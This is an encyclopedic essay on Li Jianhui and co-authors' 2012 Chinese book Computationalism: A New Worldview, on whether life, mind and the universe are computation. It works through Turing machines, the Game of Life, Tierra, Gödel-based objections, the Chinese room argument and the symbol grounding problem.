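# Li Jianhui and co-authors' Computationalism: A New Worldview and its critics

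## The book, its authors and the three claims it joins

*Computationalism: A New Worldview* (计算主义：一种新的世界观) is a Chinese work of philosophy published by China Social Sciences Press in December 2012. Its first author, Li Jianhui (李建会), is a philosopher of biology and of mind at Beijing Normal University. Computationalism is a family of views, each holding that some domain, such as living things, minds or everything there is, is computation and not just conveniently described that way. Computation here means the step-by-step transformation of states or symbols by fixed rules, as when a pupil does long division or a chip runs a program. How broadly to define the term is disputed. The book joins three computationalist claims: that life is computation, that the mind is computation, and that the whole universe may be.

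The book won a third prize in philosophy in China's seventh national university research awards, and the winners' list, *第七届高等学校科学研究优秀成果奖（人文社会科学）获奖成果名单*, names Li, Fu Zheng (符征) and Zhang Jiang (张江). Yu Xiaojing (于小晶) is also named elsewhere as a co-author, but that name is not on the list, and the book's entry lacks the character 等 ("and others") that marks works with further authors.

The collaborators' other work with Li suggests what each brought to the book. Zhang and Li wrote *Digital Genesis* (2006), a book on artificial life, the attempt to build systems with the features of life in software, hardware or chemistry. Fu and Li (2013), in *灵魂的数学化和心灵的机械化*, traced the idea that the mind computes back to Pythagoras and Plato. Li and Yu (2014), in *4E+S*, examined a group of theories that tie thinking to the body and its surroundings and oppose the computational account.

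The text of the 2012 book is hard to obtain, so the accounts here of Li's positions on life and the universe, and of Fu and Li's on the mind, come from their articles and from Li's summary of an earlier book. They should not be taken as summaries of chapters in the 2012 book.

### From a tool to a worldview

Li began with a more modest thesis in *計算機仿真實驗* (Computer Simulation Experiments, 2001), which compared the computer with Galileo's controlled experiment as a new means of studying nature. Some questions can't be studied by real experiment. Nobody can watch a cloud of gas in a distant galaxy contract into a star with planets, or double the carbon dioxide in the air and wait fifty years to measure the temperature. A computer can simulate such cases, but using it this way doesn't imply that the star or the atmosphere is computing anything.

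Li soon took up the larger idea of computationalism. A 2002 collection of Li's essays already has a part on it, according to the contents listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. In the same year Li began a research project for the Ministry of Education called "Life, Intelligence and Computation". In *走向计算主义* (Towards Computationalism), Li (2003) pointed to the sequencing of the human genome, DNA computers, artificial life and artificial intelligence, and concluded from them that the universe is a vast computing system and that the book of nature, which Galileo had said was written in the language of mathematics, is written in algorithms.

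A book with nearly the same title came out in January 2004. Li (2006), in *Towards Computationalism*, summarised it chapter by chapter. All seven chapters concern artificial life, covering its challenge to philosophy, its theoretical basis, its methods, its software and hardware branches, whether its products are alive, and whether they are as real as we are. Li introduced the wider worldview only at the end of the summary, writing that several sciences treat intelligence as computation too, and that one can "go even further" and see the universe, "in some sense", as a huge computational system. A 2006 textbook, *Philosophy of Life Science*, also began with artificial life and presented the computationalist worldview as one of its implications.

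By 2012 the title itself presented computationalism as a worldview. Li's faculty page at Beijing Normal University, *LI Jianhui*, lists a 2016 book under the English title *Computationalism and Its Main Difficulties*, then *Formalization of Mind and Its Challenges* (2017) and a 2018 book on a "transcranial" theory of cognition, in which thinking extends beyond the skull. Li may have retreated from computationalism about the mind, but not about the universe, or at least not simply. In *宇宙是一个计算机吗?* (Is the Universe a Computer?), Li and Xia (2018) still presented the computing universe as a new worldview and looked to a broader notion of computation to defend it against its critics.

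### Three claims, and why none brings the others with it

The life claim is that living things are processes of a certain form, which Li called a "special algorithm" in his 2006 summary, and that chemistry is only one way of running it. The mind claim, or cognitive computationalism, is that thinking is computation over mental representations, which are inner states that stand for things. In *认知计算主义的六个里程碑* (Six Milestones of Cognitive Computationalism), Fu and Li (2015) identified a further idea at the core of the tradition, that a brain and a computer could carry out that computation equally well. The universe claim, or pancomputationalism, is that every physical system computes, or that the universe as a whole does.

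Chinese authors use one word, 计算主义 (computationalism), for all three claims, but often mean only one or two of them. Ren and Hu (2007), in *为认知科学的计算主义纲领辩* (In Defence of the Computationalist Programme in Cognitive Science), used the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's theory of cognition to defend computationalism as a research programme about human thought. One can accept that programme without accepting any claim about the physical universe.

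The claims are logically independent. Suppose that physical quantities vary continuously, by laws that no step-by-step procedure can follow exactly. A pocket calculator in such a universe would still add. It is an adder because its distinguishable states (this key down, that digit lit) follow one another according to the rules of addition, and the finer physical details make no difference to that. If thinking is like adding, minds could be computational in a universe that is not.

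The claims about life and mind are also separate. A bacterium's growth and reproduction might amount to running a program even if human understanding needed something more. A machine might also think without ever having been alive, with no metabolism or offspring.

Each of the three claims needs its own support, and each can fail alone. If everything computes, then brains do, but so do livers and gravel. That would not settle whether cognitive computationalism is true, because it holds that thinking consists in one particular kind of computation, over representations. The 2006 summary describes Li's route from life to intelligence to the universe as a widening of view. Success in biology might make the wider thesis more attractive, but it cannot prove it.

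### What a Turing machine is

All three claims need a definition of computation, and the standard one comes from a problem in the foundations of mathematics. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked whether a procedure could decide if any given mathematical statement was true. Proving that no such procedure exists requires an exact definition of a procedure. Alan Turing gave one in a paper that reached the London Mathematical Society on 28 May 1936, as *AI歷史的重要里程碑* (2026) (Milestones in the History of AI) recounts.

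Turing's device is an abstract machine with an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Each square is blank or holds a symbol. A finite table of rules determines everything the machine does. For a given state and symbol read, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

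A very small machine shows the idea. The tape holds three strokes in a row, and the head starts on the leftmost. The table has two lines:

- On a stroke, leave it and move one square right.
- On a blank, write a stroke and stop.

The head passes over the three strokes, reaches a blank, writes a fourth stroke and halts, so the machine has added one. Machines with longer tables can multiply, sort lists or play chess. Turing showed that a single machine can do whatever any other machine does if that machine's table is written on its tape.

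The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that whatever a mechanical procedure can calculate, some Turing machine can calculate. It rests on the equivalence of several very different definitions of calculation that logicians proposed in the 1930s and 1940s, including Church's lambda calculus and Emil Post's rewriting systems. It is a theorem that each of these can imitate any of the others. The thesis extends this result to every mechanism that anyone might yet devise. That extension cannot be proved, so *为什么是图灵？* (Why Turing?, 2023) describes the thesis as a pragmatic consensus, neither a theorem nor a law of physics. *什么是计算?* (What Is Computation?, 2026) takes the same view and distinguishes a stronger form of the thesis, about how efficiently machines can calculate. Quantum computers may threaten the stronger form but not the original,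 since a Turing machine with enough time can calculate whatever they can.

The thesis is about procedures and does not imply that a river or a cell follows one. *为什么是图灵？* states it as the claim that the Turing machine is the most general computing device. Even this wording does not imply that everything in nature is a Turing machine, though a hasty reader might think so, because one would first have to show that a river, for example, is a computing device.

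### The Game of Life

A cellular automaton does the same sort of work without a tape or a head. It is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, and at every tick all the cells change together by one rule about their neighbours. The best known is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Cells are live or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The rule has two parts:

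- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. With any other number it dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

Take three live cells in a horizontal row on an otherwise dead grid. Players call this pattern the blinker.

```
  Start        Step 1       Step 2
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .
. . . . .    . . # . .    . . . . .
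. # # # .    . . # . .    . # # # .
. . . . .    . . # . .    . . . . .
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .
```

The first step turns the row into a column. The middle cell has two live neighbours, left and right, and survives. Each end cell has one, the middle cell, and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells and come alive. The dead cells above and below the two ends touch only two live cells each and stay dead, as do all other dead cells, which touch one or none.

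In the second step, the middle cell again has two live neighbours and survives. The top and bottom cells have one each and die, and the dead cells to the left and right of the middle have three each and come alive. This restores the original row, so the pattern alternates for ever.

The rule applies only to single cells and their neighbours, and the oscillation between row and column is a property of the whole pattern. Li's 2006 summary describes this bottom-up method as characteristic of artificial life. Larger patterns can move across the grid or emit a stream of other patterns. With a suitable starting pattern, the Game of Life's two-line rule can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. People inclined to think that the universe computes may also see the game as a picture of it, with the grid as space and the rule as physical law.

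### Does the material matter?

A reader who worked through those counts with a pencil produced a real blinker, not a drawing of one that existed elsewhere. Go stones would have worked too, because a blinker is a pattern of changes, and anything that goes through those changes has the pattern.

Substrate independence is the idea that life or mind, like the blinker, depends on organisation and not on the particular material. Li's *人工生命* (Artificial Life, 2001) made the search for principles of life that are independent of any special material the goal of the whole field, with alternatives to carbon-based life as the hoped-for result. Fu and Li apply the same idea to the mind when they describe a brain and a computer that think equally well.

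The idea that life does not depend on a particular material is weaker than computationalism, though people often confuse the two. Wings can be made of feathers, aluminium or waxed paper, but flight still requires a physical wing pushing on air, and a program that calculates the lift does not fly. If life is like flight, then a robot or a novel chemistry might be alive, but a creature inside a computer could not be. Li's summary of the 2004 book divides artificial life along this line, into a "virtual" kind in software and a "realistic" kind in hardware. The virtual kind is much harder to defend because it needs the premise that life is computation, which the realistic kind can do without.

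### Simulating a thing and being it

Most of the dispute is about the difference between saying that a computer can simulate a system and saying that the system *is* a computation. The first means that a program can take a description of the system now and work out, to some degree of accuracy, a description of it later. The second means that the system itself goes through rule-governed steps, and that going through them makes it what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* marks this difference with the word "literally". On the theory, the mind literally is a digital computer, which is a stronger claim than modelling the mind on one.

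Ren and Hu state the computationalist programme as the view that the essence of cognition is computation and that all cognitive processes are computable, as though these were the same claim. But all cognitive processes could be computable even if the essence of cognition were not computation. The paths of the planets, for example, can be computed to many decimal places, yet hardly anyone concludes that the planets are performing computations.

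The implication holds in one direction only. If a process is a computation in Turing's sense, then a Turing machine can reproduce it step for step. So a process in the brain that no Turing machine could reproduce would refute the view that the brain is one, whereas a perfect simulation of the brain would not establish it. (A computationalist who adopts a wider notion of computation, as Li and Xia did for the universe in 2018, escapes the refutation. The price is that it becomes harder to say what would count against the view.)

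However, simulating some processes does carry them out. A simulated adding machine really adds, though a simulated star gives no heat. Computationalists about life and mind believe that living and thinking are like adding in this respect, while their opponents believe they are like the star's heat. In artificial life, supporters of the strong view believe that artificial creatures are truly alive or on the way to becoming so, and supporters of the weak view believe that they are simulations.

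Even for addition, something must distinguish the machines that do it from the things that do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), the principled difference between a calculator and a rock is harder to state than it looks. Philosophers use the term "implementation" for the relation that must hold between a physical system and an abstract computation for the system to carry it out. Chalmers (2002), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, held that computation cannot have its role in the science of the mind without an account of implementation. Shagrir, in *Review of Physical Computation*, observed that the mathematical theory that began with Gödel, Church and Turing covers what an algorithm can compute and how, but gives no good answer to what it means for a physical system to compute.

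## Is life a form of computation?

Li's case that it is starts with an old puzzle about machines that copy themselves. A machine that builds its own double needs a plan of the whole machine. If the plan is one of the machine's parts, it seems to need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way out in the 1940s by dividing the machine into a tape and three working parts:

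- A constructor, A, builds whatever the tape describes.
- A copier, B, duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
- A controller, C, runs A and B in turn and attaches the new tape to the new machine.

The tape describes only A + B + C. The machine first follows the tape as instructions and then copies its marks, so the tape never has to describe itself. If a copying error changes the tape, the next generation inherits the change, as evolution requires. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, translating it into proteins and replicating it. Von Neumann worked out the scheme before anyone knew DNA's structure.

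Li (2001), in *人工生命：走向新的創世紀* (Artificial Life: Toward a New Genesis), noted that the automaton was too complex for the computers of its day. One finally ran on a screen in 1994. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas takes that run as a demonstration that life may be computational at its core. In the 2006 summary, Li concluded only that the logic of self-reproduction "can be abstracted from life itself". This is the safer conclusion, because mules are alive but do not normally reproduce, so the logic of reproduction can hardly be the whole logic of life.

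### The edge of chaos

Li then turned to cellular automata, the family of grids to which the Game of Life belongs. In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram sorted them into four classes by their long-run behaviour:

- Class 1 settles into a single uniform state.
- Class 2 settles into fixed or repeating patterns.
- Class 3 stays chaotic.
- Class 4 produces local structures that persist, some of which travel across the grid.

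Christopher Langton, who later founded artificial life as a field, looked for a number that could be calculated from the rule and used to predict the behaviour. His parameter λ (lambda) is the share of entries in the rule table that do not lead to the dead, or quiescent, state. In the Game of Life, a cell and its eight neighbours have 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements. The cell is live at the next step in 140 of them: 84 in which a live cell has two or three live neighbours, and 56 in which a dead cell has exactly three. So λ is 140/512, or about 0.27.

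Li explained that the grid settles into one stable pattern when λ is very small and becomes disordered when λ is too large. In between, at what Langton called the edge of chaos, local structures and cycles appear. In *人工生命对哲学的挑战* (The Philosophical Challenge of Artificial Life), Li (2003) wrote that this range is considered special because automata there are stable enough to store information and fluid enough to pass it on. Langton guessed that life and intelligence began in such conditions, and that the right rules might produce life in a computer too.

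Li rightly called the guess bold. Anything alive probably needs to store and transmit information, so the edge of chaos is a place to look for life, but being there doesn't show that something is alive. For example, the Game of Life is in that range, but nobody thinks a blinker, one of its simple repeating patterns, is alive.

Langton concluded that the essence of life is its form, not its matter. On this argument, biology has only one example to study, life on Earth, which uses carbon and water because those were the materials available. In a science of "life as it could be", researchers would look for the logic behind that example and try it in other materials. Li added a qualification that some enthusiasts omit, writing that life cannot do without matter but that its essence is the form of a process that matter undergoes.

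In 2003 Li still listed whether this view is correct as an open question. According to its description on PhilPeople, the 2006 textbook argues from several angles that strong artificial life is possible.

### Tierra

Li's leading example of digital life is Tierra, which the rainforest biologist Thomas Ray wrote in 1990. Its "organisms" are short machine-code programs that share one computer's memory. Each program reserves a free block of memory, copies itself there instruction by instruction, and starts the copy. Ray wrote only the first program, an 80-instruction ancestor of the others.

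The programs evolved because of the conditions they ran in. Instructions sometimes misfire, so copies vary. Memory and processor time are limited, so programs that use them efficiently leave more descendants. Once the population reaches a threshold, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the front of a queue. Every program joins the queue at birth. Errors move it forward, and successful actions move it back.

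According to Li's 2001 account, the single ancestor gave rise within hours to programs of 366 different sizes, which Ray interpreted as species. After 2.56 billion instructions, 1,180 sizes had appeared. Some of the programs were parasites, which had no copying code of their own and ran a neighbour's instead. Hyperparasites then exploited the parasites, and immune hosts appeared. Long quiet periods alternated with bursts of new forms, much like the "punctuated equilibrium" that some palaeontologists see in the fossil record.

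Ray had not written a parasite, so its appearance is a real result about evolution. Li overstated the result by writing that almost all the features of natural evolution had appeared in Tierra. A count of sizes does not measure complexity, and a parasite that has lost its copying code is simpler than its host. Ray also gave the ancestor the ability to copy itself, so Tierra provides little evidence about how life could start. Li did acknowledge that a single machine's memory and processor restricted what could evolve.

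Ray was the first to declare that such programs were alive. Langton had avoided calling any existing program alive, though he expected living ones soon.

### From an informational definition to living programs

Li has long defended the strong view of artificial life, on which programs like Ray's are alive or could become so. Beijing Normal University lists a Chinese paper of 2002 called "On the Possibility of Strong Artificial Life", and Li published an English article under the same title in 2018. The articles of 2001 and 2003 and the 2006 summary together supply an argument of this shape:

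1. What makes a thing alive is the organisation of its processes and not their material.
2. That organisation consists in how the thing stores, copies and uses information.
3. A computer can actually carry out such organisation, as opposed to describing it.
4. So there could be living things in a suitably programmed computer.

Langton's sample-of-one argument supports the first premise, and a definition from Li supports the second. Li's 2019 paper *On the Definition of Life* reviews the main existing definitions and ends by proposing "a new information definition of life".

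Definitions of this type identify living things by what they do with information, regardless of their chemistry. For example, Edge's *Is Life Analog or Digital?* defines life as a material system that can acquire, store, process and use information to organise its activities. A bacterium meets this definition, but a library does not, because it holds information without using it. A Tierra program also seems to meet it, if it counts as a material system.

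The third premise depends on Langton's point, which Li repeated in 2003, that only the components of artificial life are artificial. In the program Boids, for example, Craig Reynolds designed the bird-like figures and the rules each one follows, but nobody designed the flock, which forms when the figures follow their rules side by side. Langton held that if the parts are related in the right way, the process they support is as real as the natural one.

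### Virtual furnaces and real copies

Many critics reject that last step. Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, quotes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's remark that virtual organisms are "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot". Harnad thinks that people can interpret a simulation's symbols as heat or life, but that interpreting them this way produces neither.

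The remark is fair about furnaces, but not about everything a living thing does. A Tierra program that copies itself really does copy, just as a computer that adds really does add. The computer's memory then contains two programs instead of one, and the copy takes up space that another program could have used.

The objection applies more to some of the marks of life that Li listed in 2003 than to others. Those marks were self-replication, metabolism, responsiveness and evolution. Self-replication and evolution can happen inside a computer in the full sense, and responsiveness arguably can too, but it is harder to show that metabolism can.

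Metabolism is the chemistry by which an organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to build and repair itself. Nothing in Tierra does this. Processor time is a bit like food because programs need it and it runs short, but programs do not turn it into their own parts, and the power supply and memory chips would exist without them. Dorin (1996) treated chemical autopoiesis in physical space, a network of reactions that keeps producing its own components, as both necessary and sufficient for life. By that standard, what a system is made of matters, and researchers trying to create life by algorithm need a different, more modest goal.

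Judging from Li's general position, the answer would be that metabolism is itself a form of organisation, since an animal replaces much of its matter over the years and is still the same animal. That is true, but the pattern that persists is in the flow of matter and energy, and a pattern of symbols in memory is not obviously the same. A robot that harvested its own fuel and made its own spare parts would meet the objection, but it would be what Li calls realistic artificial life. The objection would still apply to artificial life that exists only as software.

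The nearest Chinese counterpart to this objection concerns consciousness. In *从可朽计算看心灵上传* (Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation), Wang Huaping (王华平), a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, argues that consciousness depends on dissipative processes, which use up energy, in particular physical systems, so copying the abstract organisation would not reproduce consciousness. Wang is arguing against mind uploading, not Li's account of life, and someone could accept the argument and still think that a mindless program was alive. But anyone convinced by it has a reason to ask whether copying the organisation of a living thing would reproduce life, since all known life also uses up energy.

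### Does the definition assume the answer?

In Li's summary, the central claim is that if we understand life from an informational perspective, we would support strong artificial life. Few would dispute that conditional, but people disagree about whether to understand life that way, and a definition cannot settle the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the opposite example, in which defining life as "carbon-based reproducing entities" would exclude silicon life by fiat and convince nobody who had doubts. Dorin's standard has the same weakness as Li's, since a believer in digital life has no reason to accept chemistry as a requirement.

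*The living artifacts?* reviews the standard arguments against artificial life, which are based on matter, metabolism, origin, purpose and autonomy. It finds none of them decisive unless one first accepts a particular definition of life.

Adding more conditions does not remove the difficulty. In *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, Koh and Ling (2023) require a living thing to have a boundary, a program capable of improvisation, adaptation, regeneration, and an energy system of secluded reactions that sustains the whole. They conclude that some digital organisms are alive and others are not. Their definition includes metabolism, but a critic will still ask what counts as a "reaction" inside a computer, which is the original disagreement.

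A definition of life could also gain support by correctly sorting the undisputed cases (mules, seeds and bacteria are alive, while flames and crystals are not) and explaining why living things behave as they do. Li's appeal to a sample of one does neither. If one example is too few to show that life needs chemistry, it is also too few to show that it doesn't.

### Where would a digital organism be?

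Li makes a further claim, that the virtual living world in a computer has "the same ontological status as our real world". The 2006 summary gives two grounds for it. The processes inside the computer are undoubtedly real, and the creativity of computers has shown that people can create an independent world. (Li adds that Gödel's theorem does not rule out digital life.)

Before Li wrote on the subject, Olson criticized the views of Langton, Ray and their allies. Olson asks what sort of thing a computer-generated organism is supposed to be. If it is pure information, like a program considered apart from any copy of it, then it cannot change, whereas living things grow and die. Li avoids this problem by treating life as a process in matter.

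Olson also objects to the idea that an organism in a computer is an electrical process. An elephant's metabolism is a process that the elephant undergoes, and it does not weigh five tons as the elephant does. If the metabolism were also alive, there would be two living things wherever we see one elephant. Olson argues that wherever there is a living process, we should expect a living object that undergoes it. In a computer, that object would be a spidery thing of metal and silicon that dies when the program stops. Olson finds this picture strange but thinks it is the most defensible one available.

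Olson compares the idea that a digital organism lives in an independent world with the idea that Tolkien created a real planet by writing *The Hobbit*. A program is much more detailed than a novel, but detail does not make a description true of anything. Li could reply that a program runs and a novel does not, but the thing that runs is the hardware, which is already in our world. So the reality of the computer's processes may show that a digital organism would be as real as the computer, but not that there is a second world for the organism to live in.

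### What could move the two sides

Both sides can agree on everything Tierra does and still disagree about whether an organism has to make and maintain itself physically. A better simulation will not answer that question. Finding life with a different chemistry on another planet would strengthen the view that life does not need the materials it uses on Earth, but it would still be chemical life. If digital evolution kept producing new kinds of organism indefinitely, that would show that software has everything evolution needs. A critic who thinks life requires metabolism could accept this and still deny that the digital organisms are alive.

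A successful general theory of life might provide evidence for one side. If researchers could predict which chemical mixtures would become self-sustaining cells just from how they handled information, and the energy budget followed from that, Li's second premise would have support that did not come from a definition. If researchers instead found that only systems that rebuild their own parts keep evolving for long, the critics would have a reason to treat metabolism as basic.

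Silverman and Bullock (2004), in *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, address the worry that artificial life research cannot start until everyone agrees on what life is. They compare artificial life with more orthodox scientific tools whose results also depend heavily on theory. The comparison supports artificial life as a way of doing research, but it does not show that the things under study are alive.

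### Duties to artificial beings, and theirs to us

Li's 2003 article also raised ethical and legal questions, most of which it left open. Li warned that if someone released destructive, evolving programs onto a network, they might devastate computers around the world, and society would need rules to deal with this. The danger does not depend on whether the programs are alive. The scenario was plausible, since Ray had proposed running Tierra across the internet on other machines' idle capacity, and Li's 2004 survey of digital life covers computer viruses alongside Tierra. An evolving virus is worse than an ordinary one because its author cannot know what it will turn into, and a defence that detects one version may miss later ones.

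Li also asked what we would owe, ethically and legally, to artificial beings with feeling and intelligence, whether we may destroy them, and what they would owe us.

Li tied these questions to feeling and intelligence rather than to life as such, which seems right. Ray believed that the programs in Tierra were alive, yet he also wrote the "reaper" routine that deleted them. A machine that could suffer would have a claim on us even if biologists refused to call it alive. Whether strong artificial life is true therefore doesn't settle whether we have duties to programs or machines.

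Copying complicates the question of whether we may destroy such a being. Stopping a program that can resume from a saved state may be closer to anaesthesia than to killing, while deleting the last copy looks much more like death. Artificial beings would have duties to us only if they had some ability to understand those duties. A being that could feel pain but could not reason about right and wrong would owe us nothing, just as an infant owes us nothing.

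People would then be responsible for digital life's behaviour, and Li (2006), in *数字生命的哲学思考* (Philosophical Reflections on Digital Life), asked whether its makers are ethically and legally responsible for creating it. The question now covers more because Chinese writers have broadened the term. *从"智人"到"数字人"* (From Homo sapiens to Digital Beings, 2024) counts AI programs, virtual humans and attempts at digital immortality as "digital life", and their makers are mostly companies with customers rather than biologists running experiments.

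## Is the mind a computation, and could a machine have one?

A program might think without being alive, so cognitive computationalism needs its own argument. In their 2013 article, Fu and Li trace the idea from Greek talk of a mathematical soul into two lines of work in early modern Europe. Some thinkers looked for mechanical explanations of mental activity, which Fu and Li treat as the hardware side of the idea, and others looked for formal rules of thought, the software side. Thomas Hobbes, for instance, described reasoning as a kind of reckoning. Idealist philosophers soon rejected these ideas as vague, and they produced results only in the twentieth century.

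Turing's machine removed the vagueness, but Turing did not turn it into a model of the mind. According to *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts took that step in 1943. They reasoned that a neuron is an on-off device, because it fires if its excitation reaches a threshold and otherwise does not. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, since both inputs must fire, and "or" if its threshold is one, since either input is enough. Networks of such units can do what a digital circuit does.

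In the 2015 article, Fu and Li credit the later tradition with six influential propositions about machines and minds. The propositions differ in emphasis, but all treat the mind as computation over mental representations that a brain or a computer could carry out equally well. On this view, a computer running the right program would have a mind rather than imitate one. Fu and Li add that the propositions still need testing and revision.

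### How a belief can move a body

Ren and Hu complained in 2007 that Chinese work on computationalism tended to criticise the theory and had hardly studied it. They defend the theory using Zenon Pylyshyn's account of how psychology explains behaviour.

Suppose three people leave a building because they believe it is on fire. One smelled smoke, another heard a bell, and the third got a phone call. These stimuli have almost nothing physical in common, so an explanation that covers all three has to mention what the people believed. But if only physical events cause anything, it is puzzling how the content of a belief can move a body, especially when there is no fire.

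A computer shows one way this could work. It can follow a rule that lets it write down P whenever it holds a string of the form "P and Q". The computer responds only to the shapes of the marks, yet if the first sentence is true, the second is too, so its physical steps match the relations between the sentences' meanings. Pylyshyn proposed that brains encode the contents of beliefs and goals in the same general way. This is probably the best reason to take cognitive computationalism seriously, though it depends on the marks already meaning something.

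Pylyshyn also wanted a model to reach the right answers in the same way people do. One program might add by counting upwards and another by looking sums up in a table. The first slows down as the numbers grow and the second does not, so timing can show which of them resembles a child doing arithmetic. He also separated reasoning from the mind's "functional architecture", the basic operations that biology fixes. If a process stays the same when a person's beliefs and goals change, he counted it as part of the architecture. In a familiar visual illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them, so that part of vision seems to belong to the architecture. Tests like these can show that the theory is wrong about particular cases, which isn't possible with a loose comparison between brains and computers.

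Ren and Hu conceded that computationalism avoids consciousness and emotion. They also accepted much of a well-known Chinese critique of the general thesis, Liu Xiaoli's *计算主义质疑* (Questioning Computationalism, 2003). They report that Liu found limits in handling knowledge, in simulating something as complicated as the brain, and in adapting to and learning from an environment. On knowledge, Liu argued that any real problem draws on an indefinite amount of cultural background knowledge, most of which symbolic logic cannot supply.

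That objection was fair to the expert systems of the time, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. Language models have since picked up much background knowledge from text, and they run on ordinary computers, so the limit applied only to one way of programming. In *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, Miłkowski called the objection about common sense the only one with any initial plausibility, and noted that machines were acquiring more and more common sense.

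Liu also wrote that consciousness is intentional, self-referring, non-local and emergent, and that these features clearly go beyond algorithms. But algorithms can produce at least two of them, emergence and self-reference. Flocks emerge from the simple rules of Boids, and von Neumann's automaton contains and copies its own description. Intentionality, the way a thought is about something, is much harder to get from rules.

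### Gödel's theorem

The mathematical objection starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. If a formal system S is strong enough for simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then there is a true statement of arithmetic that S cannot prove.

Gödel found a way to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so that arithmetic can express facts about what S proves. He then built a sentence, G, that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, it would also prove that G is provable, because the arithmetic in S is enough to check a proof. But that is the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore does not prove G, and so G is true.

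Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, turned this against the computational mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a mathematician's mind is a Turing machine. Then everything the mathematician can prove is provable in some formal system S.
2. S cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
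4. So the mathematician's mind is not that machine, and the same reasoning works against any other.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if the argument succeeds, the computational theory of mind is false and no machine could have all of our cognitive abilities. In his 2003 retrospect, Lucas acknowledged that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines, but he thought Gödel's offered something more.

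The gap is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, G is true, and S can prove that conditional as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. We may well know this about a short list of familiar axioms. But S is supposed to capture everything the mathematician could ever prove, and it might have a huge number of rules. Nobody can tell just by looking at such a system that it will never produce a contradiction. People also contradict themselves without noticing, as Miłkowski points out, so we can't assume that the system is consistent.

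Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes the gap look permanent, since no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The same would be true of a mathematician who was a consistent machine. So the theorems are compatible with our being machines, provided that we cannot prove our own consistency, and there is no sign that we can.

In a 2006 summary, Li denied that Gödel's theorem rules out digital life. Li is right, because a living thing, such as a bacterium, doesn't have to prove anything. Defending the same claim about digital minds requires the longer reply above. In *Philosophical Criticism of Algorithmism*, Gao Siyang and Hao Yanjun still hold that an algorithmic view of the world has no satisfactory answer to Gödel or to the problem of consciousness, but they are too pessimistic about Gödel.

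The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 count against the claim that machines cannot do original mathematics. They do not affect Lucas's argument, because Lucas never denied that machines can prove theorems. They also do not settle whether the systems understood anything or were conscious.

### What do the symbols mean?

Mao Huabin and Gao Xinmin (2005), in *从意向性看人工智能的发展方向* (The Direction of AI from the Standpoint of Intentionality), describe at length John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument about understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rulebook. When notes in Chinese come in through a window, he matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes other characters back. The people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but he does not understand a word. Searle argues that a computer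 running the program does nothing he did not do, so it does not understand either. His reason is that minds have content, which a purely formal program is not enough to produce.

Defenders usually reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors, and still understand no Chinese. Defenders can insist that his head would then contain a second mind that does understand it, but at this point each side is mostly repeating the intuition it started with.

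Miłkowski instead allows that symbols in a computer may mean nothing by themselves, and that meaning may need something besides computation, such as the right history or biological function. The brain could still be a computer, because a device can compute without meaningful symbols. This reply defends the claim that thinking *involves* computation, but not the claim Fu and Li attribute to the tradition, that the mind just is computation over representations. A representation already stands for something, so if computation cannot supply that meaning, the definition depends on something other than computation.

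Stevan Harnad, who made the remark about virtual furnaces, recast the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) by asking how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system instead of depending on the meanings in our heads. Defining symbols only by other symbols is like trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. He proposed building symbols up from the senses. A system would start with the many shapes that apples project onto the retina, then pick out the features those shapes share, such as rough roundness, and attach the word "apple" to those features.

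Mao and Gao similarly compared a computer to an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because the likeness exists only for us. But they left open the possibility that machines could mean something. They noted that most computer models of the time were connected to the world only by a keyboard, and hoped for brain-like networks that could relate symbols to objects and ignore irrelevant information. A machine that reliably recognised Churchill's face would differ from the ant, though Searle would say that its camera had only given it more symbols.

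Li returned to the symbol grounding problem with Haohao Mao in *The Difficulties in Symbol Grounding Problem and the Direction for Solving It* (2022). They find inconsistencies in all the proposed solutions, including Harnad's. They also reject a proposal to split the problem into an easy part and a hard part, as philosophers do with consciousness, because anything that current theories cannot explain would end up in the hard part and stay there. They treat symbol grounding as the general question of how an AI system could have intentionality, and propose a direction for answering it.

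The article allows that a machine might have real understanding. It also holds that meaning still needs explaining once the program is running, which the 2015 formula about brain and computer doesn't obviously allow for. One of the journal's referees wanted a much bigger break from computationalism. In the published report, the referee calls the methodology "fundamentally flawed" and objects to starting from computational models at all, arguing that the thing to explain is a living being's effort to keep itself going.

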